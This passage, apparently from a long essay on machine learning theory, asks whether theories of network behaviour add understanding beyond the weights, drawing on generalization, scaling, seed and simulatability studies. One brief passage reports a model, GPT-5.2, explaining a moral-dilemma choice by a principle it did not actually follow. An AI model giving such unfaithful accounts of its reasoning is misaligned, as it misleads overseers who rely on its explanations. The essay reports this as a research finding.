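where K_M and K_G are the two predictors' sizes in bits. The factor N^(1−α) also appears in the equation for personas, but there N counts examples in a prompt.

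In an invented example, α is 0.5, γ·ΔL is 0.02 and ΔK is 4. After 10,000 steps the log-odds are 0.02 × √10,000 − 4 = −2, so the network's output is 12 percent memorizing. That share rises to 50 percent after 40,000 steps and 98 percent after 160,000.

### How well the theory predicted the networks

Each test used 11 training runs, each with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. The team recorded the networks' outputs at many points during training and used them to map behavior across combinations of training time and number of tasks. They fitted the parameters γ, α and β to 80 percent of the combinations and held out the rest. They repeated the test with other network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes, for a total of 72 maps.

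In the regression setting, the theory's predictions had an average R² of 0.97, so their squared error was 3 percent of the error from always guessing the average. R² is a stricter test than correlation. The average rank correlation in the urn setting was 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92. An earlier method fitted a separate mixture of strategies at every point on the map, so it would have needed more than 900 fitted numbers for many of these maps and couldn't predict a combination it had not been fitted to.

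This is strong evidence that three numbers can summarize 11 training runs, but weaker evidence about new networks, because the held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones and the 72 maps together used 216 fitted numbers. One of the three numbers, β, falls exponentially as part of the network gets wider. A theorist could use that pattern to set β for a width that nobody has trained, which would be a harder test than refitting it.

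The theory also predicts when generalization gives way to memorization. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover:

N* = (ΔK/(γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

In the invented example, the crossover comes at 40,000 steps. Doubling ΔK moves it to 160,000, so the crossover time grows faster than the complexity penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that it would also grow faster than the number of tasks. To check, they trained a network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and one on 512 urns for 10 million, instead of the usual 100,000. The crossover times grew as predicted, but the last two crossovers came later than the theory predicted. They think this is because a gradually falling learning rate, which had kept the networks close to the theory, loses its effect in long runs.

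The equation implies that a network trained on enough tasks should still eventually turn toward memorizing, whereas earlier researchers had concluded that further training only brings it closer to the generalizing predictor. Even networks trained on many tasks did drift slowly toward memorizing. If the two predictors give almost the same outputs, however, ΔL is close to zero and the crossover may never happen.

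Someone with the weights of a network that generalizes can measure exactly how well it generalizes, but running the network doesn't show whether another million training steps would turn it into a memorizer. The objector could find out by continuing the training. The main regression experiments each took at most two days of computing, so this is practical for these networks.

The theory would be more valuable for a large language model, but nobody has shown that it works there. The networks in these tests were tiny, and the researchers had designed the tasks so that they could write down both strategies in advance. Nobody has a complete list of the strategies available to Llama. The predictions also covered only sequences from tasks used in training, although the two strategies matter most on unfamiliar tasks. The theory doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when a network follows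 neither strategy. Finally, a file's compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to learn what the file does.

### Scaling laws

The best-known laws that hold across language models are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, training data and training computation. For models with similar architectures, the part of the loss that more resources can remove follows a power law. For example, if the exponent is 0.1, ten times as much computation leaves 10^(−0.1), or 79 percent, of that part. A developer can fit the law to small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it.

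Simon and colleagues describe scaling laws as reliable but unexplained, which in Seidenberg's terms makes them descriptive theories rather than explanatory ones. Researchers have proposed that the exponents come from the structure of the data, for instance from skills whose frequencies themselves follow a power law. But the architecture and the training algorithm may also matter. Despite recent progress, no theory can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings, so developers have to measure them for each family of models.

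Scaling laws also predict little about particular behaviors, because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied tasks in which networks have to handle longer inputs than they saw in training. At a given size, some random seeds produced networks that did well and others produced networks that did badly, with few in between. Depending on which seeds were chosen, the same ability could appear to grow smoothly with size or to arrive suddenly. A safety team that tests one seed at each size could easily mistake chance differences between seeds for a scaling law.

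A related theory already saves developers work. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, normally needs retuning when a network gets wider. Simon and colleagues describe a theory of infinitely wide networks that shows how to rescale the training settings so that the best learning rate hardly changes with width. Developers can then tune a small network and reuse the result on a large one. The small network's weights don't contain the rescaling rule, so the theory clearly adds something to them, though it describes training rather than behavior.

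### The argument from universality

In physics, universality means that systems that differ in detail show the same large-scale behavior. Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks show it too. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. They reason that a behavior shared by many networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common, so it should have a simpler description than any one of them.

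This is part of their case for "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training shapes networks, modeled on the branches of physics that study motion. It would predict average quantities instead of individual weights. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability much as physics complements biology, because equations about averages won't reveal what a particular part of a network means.

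The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made a more demanding argument in "Minimal Model Explanations" (2014). One of their examples is a model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between points on a grid and collide according to a few rules. Real molecules don't move this way, but on a large scale the model flows through a pipe much as water does. Batterman and Rice argued that an explanation of the flow has to show why the other details of real fluids make no difference, and that pointing to features the model shares with water is not enough. Physicists can show this with the renormalization group, a method that describes a system at coarser and coarser scales to find which details still matter.

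By this standard, finding the same S-shaped curve in three language models is a good start. The theorist still has to show why differences in architecture, data and random seed don't change the curve. Mathematicians did this for nerve cells, showing why cells with different chemistry start firing in the same way.

Universality also doesn't guarantee that a theory of the shared behavior will be short. Nearly all language models will say that the capital of France is Paris, and they agree on most other capitals. A description of what they share can leave out each model's mistakes, so it is simpler than a description of any one model, but it still has to include the list of capitals. A shared behavior has a short description only if its cause does, and models trained on similar texts can learn the same long list of facts.

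### Runs that differ only in seed

"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" (2020) shows how much the seed can matter. Thomas McCoy, who later led the letter-counting tests on GPT-4, and two colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the seed for this last stage of training. On ordinary test sentences, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They also tested whether the copies recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on sentences like these ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

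Later research on whole pre-training runs suggests that model size matters. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Early in training, the models all became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then grew apart when they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Trott found the same pattern in how models learn to choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him".

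Agreement also depends on the type of word. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds came to agree closely on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended up further apart than before training. This fits the results of *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which scored models from 0 to 1 on many points of grammar. Across three seeds, the median gap between the best and worst score was only 0.02, but a tenth of the gaps were above 0.16.

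A theory of subject–verb agreement is therefore more likely to hold for the next training run than a theory of how a model uses rare names. The trend with size is encouraging for theorists, but the largest models compared were about a twentieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The trend also supports the objector, because if large models with different seeds do behave alike, the weights of one are a good guide to the others.

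### Different algorithms for the same task

Networks with identical scores may still use different methods. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. Each network had two attention layers, which mix in information from other tokens, although one is enough for the task. When the numbers ranged from 1 to 128, 100 random seeds produced 26 networks that used both layers and 74 that used only the first. All 100 sorted lists of 16 perfectly, but only those that used both layers could also sort longer lists.

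The difference comes from numbers that are close together. In a random list of 16 numbers between 1 and 128, about one in eight is followed in sorted order by the next integer. In a list of 64, half are, and in a list of all 128, every number except the last is. The one-layer solution can't sort a run of consecutive integers even in a short list. In the two-layer solution, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones.

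Someone who expects simple solutions to generalize better would have predicted the opposite. But more layers don't reliably improve generalization either. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions did better on longer lists.

The team also found that they could control the outcome by changing the size of the initial weights, which are random with a typical size of 0.01 in each layer. Raising the size to 0.013 in the second layer made every network use both layers, while after raising it to 0.012 in the first layer, none did. Anyone with a network's weights can tell which solution it has by removing the second attention layer and checking whether the network still sorts. But those weights don't show how common each solution is among other seeds, or how to get the other one.

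These results also suggest a possible weakness in the theory of memorizing and generalizing. Its equation has no term for the seed or the initial size of the weights, so it predicts the same behavior however a network starts. That prediction would be seriously wrong for a task like sorting, where how the network starts determines which algorithm it learns.

Language models trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models to track objects through a series of rearrangements, and found evidence of one algorithm in some models and another in others. The algorithm varied with architecture, size and starting weights.

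### When two networks count as the same

Whether two networks use the same algorithm can depend on how closely researchers look. One study of networks that add numbers as if on a clock identified two methods, called Clock and Pizza. Gatmiry and colleagues note that later researchers have argued that some such methods are only different ways of carrying out one algorithm.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what networks share despite such differences. He trained three small transformers with different seeds to predict a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common. In each network, he found a core of three dimensions of activity, out of 64, that was necessary and sufficient for the task. These cores pointed in almost unrelated directions in the three networks but carried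 nearly identical information, and their dynamics matched those of the process that generated the data.

Schiffman also found a single direction that controls subject–verb agreement in each of six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Reversing that direction made the models prefer plural verbs for singular subjects and singular verbs for plural ones. This is good evidence that a short theory can hold for networks with completely different weights.

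The evidence is less clear for completing the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Schiffman reports that GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models handle this task in closely related ways. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found a sharp difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They altered parts of each network that don't matter for the task, producing variants that use the same algorithm. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to another network, the two score near 1. If it is always closer to its own variants, they score 0. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. The two studies compared different models and used different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a theorist who cited only one could mislead readers.

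A similar problem affects the idea that all capable networks are converging on one way of representing the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some standard measures give high similarity scores to unrelated networks if the networks are wide enough. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 such pairs, so some will match well by chance.

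Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that one network's response to a picture of a dog might be paired with the other's response to the word "bridge". They counted only similarity well above the shuffled level. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Items still had similar close neighbors across networks, but the distances between those neighbors did not match.

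In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbor test was local and did not use exact distances, whereas the overall tests did use them. They devised an overall test that does not compare exact distances. It links all the items into the tree with the shortest total length, then checks which links two networks share. On this test, more capable networks did become more alike. The trend was weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.

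These studies compare internal activity, so they don't directly show which theories of behavior will transfer. They do suggest that a theorist should test the ranking of effects by size separately from the sizes themselves, because the ranking may hold for many networks even when the sizes hold for only one.

### A protocol for new networks

The equation for personas is a good candidate for such a test, because Bigelow and colleagues refitted all four of its numbers for each model. The following steps would show how much of the equation carries over:

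1. State which networks the theory covers, such as other seeds of the same model, other sizes, other families or models trained on changed data.
2. Before looking at the new networks, decide how to set each quantity. Some stay fixed at their old values. Others follow from a rule, such as one that links β to a network's width. The rest need refitting, with a stated number of runs. For personas, the additive form should stay fixed, and α might too if evidence builds up in the same way in different models. The starting point b and the evidence weight γ probably need refitting for each model and persona. The steering effect a certainly does, because each model has its own steering vector.
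3. Test networks that played no part in developing the theory, including at least ten seeds of one model. If 26 percent of runs behave differently, as in the sorting experiment, five seeds will miss all of them 22 percent of the time and ten seeds will miss them 5 percent of the time.
4. Compare the theory with the old network as well as with a naive guess. Someone who has the old weights can run them and predict that the new network will give the same answers, so the theory has to do better than that.

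Suppose the old network has b at −4, γ at 1 and α at 0.5, so it gives the persona's answer half the time after 16 examples. A new network has the same b and α, but its γ is 0.67. After 16 examples, it gives that answer about 21 percent of the time, so a prediction copied from the old network would be off by 29 percentage points. If the theorist can keep b and α fixed and estimate γ from a few runs, the equation predicts the rest of the new curve, including that it reaches 50 percent at about 36 examples.

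The results would mean different things:

| Result on the new networks | What follows |
|---|---|
| The old values predict well and beat the old network | The theory covers these networks and can replace some runs |
| The theory works only after refitting a few numbers | Its form is general, but its numbers belong to each network |
| The old network predicts just as well | The networks are alike, and the theory adds nothing to the old weights here |
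| The theory works for some seeds and fails for others | It describes one of several solutions, and the theorist has to say how to recognize that solution |
| The theory fails even after refitting, or each network needs its own extra term | It describes only the network it came from |

For the persona equation, the last result would be clearest in the effect of steering. The equation can't fit either of two new networks if the same push adds 2 to the log-odds in both without examples, but after 25 examples adds 0.5 in one and 4 in the other.

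## Checking whether a theory gives people understanding

A theory that holds for many networks may still be only a shorter program to run. Theorists usually also hope that people who know the theory will understand the model. Tests can check whether they do, but must distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding.

### What understanding adds to prediction

Anyone who can run Llama can predict its answers without understanding them, so understanding must involve more than correct predictions. Many philosophers describe understanding as an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines and so can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

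The philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion for understanding is easy to turn into a test. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. They understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory, in a way that fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

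The equation for personas is intelligible in this sense to anyone comfortable with square roots and log-odds. It lets them see at once two consequences that nobody can see by looking at eight billion weights. If α is 0.5, evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples, so a model that starts twice as far from switching, with b at −8 instead of −4, needs four times as many examples to switch. Steering will also matter most near the switch and very little where the model is almost certain.

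Whether a theory is intelligible depends on who uses it. De Regt and Dieks (2003) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that the standard for intelligibility varies with the context and can change over time. An equation that a physicist can reason with may be useless to a company's policy team.

The review also raises two problems. First, a just-so story, invented after the fact to fit the evidence, might meet de Regt's conditions. For example, "The model got into character" is easy to grasp and fits almost any result. Second, some philosophers value explanations only as a means to correct predictions and would call any further benefit a psychological crutch. This view is close to the weak form of the redundancy objection, that a theory adds only convenience.

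Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), gives a method for deciding what an explanation should leave out. It starts with a description of causes that guarantees the event, then removes every detail that the guarantee doesn't need. The remaining details are the ones that made a difference to the event. In the five-unit network, this method would remove input B, because B never changes whether the output unit switches on.

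Applying the method to a language model takes an extra step, because the theorist first has to decide how large a change in probability counts as a difference. Almost every weight affects a probability at least slightly, so an explanation that had to guarantee the exact probability could leave out hardly anything.

### Whether a false theory can give understanding

Elgin argues in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007) that understanding can't require truth, because science relies on idealizations that are strictly false. Physicists, for example, treat gas molecules as points that never attract one another. Similarly, Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that idealizations help people see causal patterns that a more accurate account would hide. Elgin doesn't think that accepting a useful falsehood is enough for understanding, and her account also requires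 a kind of know-how (Gordon 2019, *Elgin on understanding*).

The persona equation contains at least one idealization, since it treats all prompts with the same number of examples alike. Strevens would allow this if the differences between those prompts did not affect the behavior. Elgin and Potochnik could allow it even if the differences had some effect, as long as ignoring them helped people grasp the pattern.

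*The truth about better understanding?* argues, against Elgin, that understanding does require truth. Theorists of language models can largely avoid this dispute, because the weights let them measure how false an idealization is. For example, "Llama's log-odds follow this equation" is false, but "Llama's average log-odds stay within 0.3 of this equation for up to 128 examples" could be true, and anyone with the weights can check it.

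People who insist on truth have a good reason, which is that a poor explanation can resolve someone's puzzlement just as well as a good one, as the philosopher Carl Hempel warned. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are far wrong. De Regt therefore holds that people can understand something without feeling that they do, and vice versa. So a reader's report that an equation made everything clear is very weak evidence for the equation.

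Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that a completely faithful explanation of a model would equal the model. This supports the objection that a theory is redundant once the weights are known, but only if the goal is complete faithfulness. Complete faithfulness isn't enough to give people understanding, since someone can download an exact copy of Llama without understanding it.

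Rudin was writing about decisions such as bail and parole, where an explanation that is wrong in cases nobody has identified can harm someone. For the same reason, the persona equation is unsuitable for judging a single prompt. Rudin's argument is weaker when people use a theory to reason about a trend, and people with the weights can find out which cases the theory gets wrong.

### Sullivan on opaque models

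The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a network to understand the world without knowing how it works inside. One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two types sit on a grid, and a coin moves if more than 70 percent of its neighbors are of the other type. The grid ends up segregated, even though coins can be in the minority without moving.

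People can learn from the result of Schelling's rule without knowing how a computer carries it out, and Schelling originally worked without one. They did need evidence that the preferences in the rule influence where real families live, but researchers found only limited evidence of this, and only years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and thinks it limits understanding much more than opacity does.

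The comparison with trained networks is imperfect because nobody chooses the rule that a network learns. Schelling chose his rule and could state it in a sentence, so only the details of carrying it out were hidden. Even a network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white, 28-by-28-pixel images has about 10^236 possible inputs, and nobody has a short statement of what it computes for all of them. Scientists may get accurate predictions and ideas about what to study next from such a network without being able to explain why the predictions are right.

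Sullivan has since qualified the argument, saying in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that scientists need more transparency when the risk from a mistake is greater.

Her argument is about using a network to understand something else, and she accepts that people who ask how a model works need to know its workings. When the network is itself the subject, the argument supports both sides. The weights have no link uncertainty, because they produce the behavior. But if people can understand segregation without knowing the details of a program, they may also be able to understand Llama's answers without knowing the details of its layers.

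The persona equation is in roughly the same position as Schelling's model before there was evidence to test it against. It shows how adding up evidence could produce an S-shaped curve. Swapping activations between prompts would help show whether Llama's curve arises that way.

### Asking people to predict a model's answers

Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations make models more simulatable. They asked 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of neural networks. Some networks classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and others used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

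In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs and outputs with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They did this with and without an explanation of the original output.

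Hase and Bansal designed the tests to rule out easy ways to succeed. They never tested students on the inputs that had been explained, so students couldn't get the network's output directly from an explanation. They balanced the network's correct and incorrect outputs, so students couldn't succeed by working out the right answer themselves. They also required a prediction for every input, so students couldn't answer only when an explanation applied.

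Before seeing explanations, students were right 63 percent of the time about reviews and 71 percent about incomes. The team compared five types of explanation on each kind of data and in each kind of test, which makes 20 comparisons. Only two showed a statistically significant gain:

- LIME, which lists the features that mattered most to an output, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points.
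- Showing the most similar case from a stored set raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10.

With 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped in the counterfactual test.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapted the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers. A good explanation should let a reader infer the model's answers to other questions, and the inferences should be correct.

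Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

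Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent with explanations. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the improvement in accuracy as consistent, but two of the seven types of altered question showed no gain. Two percentage points over 700 predictions is 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. A study with separate groups would need about 9,000 predictions per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that small.

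The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

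Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested short verbal theories about how a model changes during training. They trained a large open model to play the board game Diplomacy and used automated methods to generate hypotheses. One hypothesis was that the model increasingly divides the map into "your area" and "my area". Volunteers then judged which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis.

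Across 18 hypotheses, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28. Three experts had rated the hypotheses that a language model wrote from summaries of the games as the most helpful, with an average of 0.90 out of 1, but only one of those the volunteers tried raised their accuracy. The 32 volunteers gave 277 responses, about 15 per hypothesis, so the individual figures are rough. Some pairs of passages also contained no instance of the behavior that the hypothesis described, so it couldn't help with them. But the gap between the ratings and the results fits the other two experiments.

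### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers use language models as the predictors. Explanations look much more helpful in these experiments. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. On balance, the explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' errors.

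However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

These gains may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of two language models by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the volunteers. The comparison is inexact, because the language models also judged explanations from models other than GPT-4. But even on the questions that the volunteers answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that a hypothesis about switching to foreign languages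 raised language models' accuracy by 34 points, while the version given to volunteers lowered theirs by 28.

Language models can also predict well without using the explanations they are given. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of those outputs were wrong. On several datasets, the models were right more than 70 percent of the time with no examples or explanations, and adding explanations changed their predictions very little. To make the models rely on the explanations, the team replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1". The highest-scoring "explanation" then just revealed the hidden names.

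*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which also used a language model as the predictor, found that rewriting explanations more fluently didn't necessarily make them more useful. So neither good prose nor a high score from a language model is evidence that a theory will help people.

### A test in which everyone has the weights

All these experiments tested explanations written in words or given as lists of features. A fair test of the persona equation would give the weights to every participant, because the redundancy objection is about people who have them. The task could be to find, with as few measurements of the model as possible, how many examples Llama needs before the probability of a new persona's answer reaches 50 percent.

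Participants who know the equation, and have good reason to think that α is 0.5, need two measurements to find the switch. If the probability is 1.8 percent with no examples and 11.9 percent with 4, the log-odds are −4 and −2, so γ is 1 and the switch is at 16 examples. Participants without the equation can try 64 examples, then 32 or 96, and keep halving the range. They need about seven measurements, so knowing the equation saves only about five.

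The equation saves more measurements if the task is to find the switch at ten steering strengths. Participants with the equation need one more measurement, to find the effect of steering, and can calculate the rest. Participants without it may need up to 70, although they could save some by guessing from the pattern of earlier results. If the equation is wrong for the new persona, participants who trust it will do worse. The experimenter should therefore record participants' confidence as well as their errors, because a theory that raises confidence without reducing errors is worse than no theory.

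### A checklist of explanatory virtues

Reviewers who can't run an experiment can still check a theory for signs of quality. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi compiled a list of these from the philosophy of science in *Evaluating Explanations*, where they call them explanatory virtues. They designed the list for mechanistic interpretability, but most of it also applies to theories of behavior:

| Virtue | What to ask | The persona equation |
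|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable does the theory make the data behind it? | It does well on averages over prompts and less well on single prompts |
| Precision | How much does it rule out? | Steering has to add the same amount to the log-odds at any number of examples |
| Simplicity | How short is it, and how many things does it assume? | It has four numbers, but a new set for each model and persona |
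| Fruitfulness | Does it work on data that its authors didn't have? | Its form also fits a task with financial news, but only with refitted numbers |
| Being hard to vary | Does every small change cost more in length than it gains in fit? | Adding examples and steering together is hard to change, but α is easy to adjust |
| Lawfulness | Does it rest on general principles? | Bayes' rule explains the addition but not α |

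Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary when choosing between explanations. The equation's form does better on these three criteria than its numbers do.

They also require a valid explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a chain of causes through real parts of the network. The equation is falsifiable but doesn't trace such a chain, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation by their standard.

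One of their formulas measures how well a theory connects separate observations by comparing the probability of all the data together with the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose a theory predicts that two answers are each equally likely to be yes or no but always match. Two yeses then have a probability of 1/2 together, while the product is 1/4, so the theory scores one bit. Oddly, a version of the persona equation with fixed numbers, applied to independently sampled answers, scores zero, although it describes the effects of examples and steering in one line. Reviewers should therefore treat this score with caution.

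Ayonrinde and Jaburi chose these virtues as signs that an explanation is true. A theory could have all of them and still be too hard for its intended users to reason with, so the checklist can't replace a test with people.

### If AI systems understand networks first

A theory that helps people understand networks may still be unnecessary if people don't have to do the understanding themselves. AI systems may come to understand networks before people do, and they don't need a theory short enough for a person to read. Language models can already work out some facts about small networks from the weights.

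Simon and colleagues reply to this argument that theory is already useful and will become more so as it develops. They also think AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and by itself, so breakthroughs are more likely to come from human experts working with it. Finally, they argue that if the aim is safety, people will have to oversee AI systems, and a theory people can read helps them do so.

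The reply about usefulness holds for the rules for setting learning rates, which already save developers work. The reply about human experts is a forecast of how AI research will go, and theorists would be unwise to base their argument on it.

The oversight reply is the most relevant to theories of behavior, but it depends on several assumptions. One, which Simon and colleagues state, is that people don't trust AI systems to police themselves. Another is that a readable theory exists for the behavior that worries the overseers. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go gives a reason to doubt this when the behavior depends on a great many facts. The reply also assumes that overseers have to understand the theory itself. Sometimes they might need only a proof that a trusted program has checked, although they would still have to understand what the proof establishes.

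Oversight also requires more than being able to read a theory. If an AI system writes the explanations, overseers may become much more confident but hardly more accurate, like Hong and Roth's volunteers. A theory with numerical predictions gives them some protection, whoever wrote it, because they can choose a prompt themselves, work out the theory's prediction, and run the model to check it.
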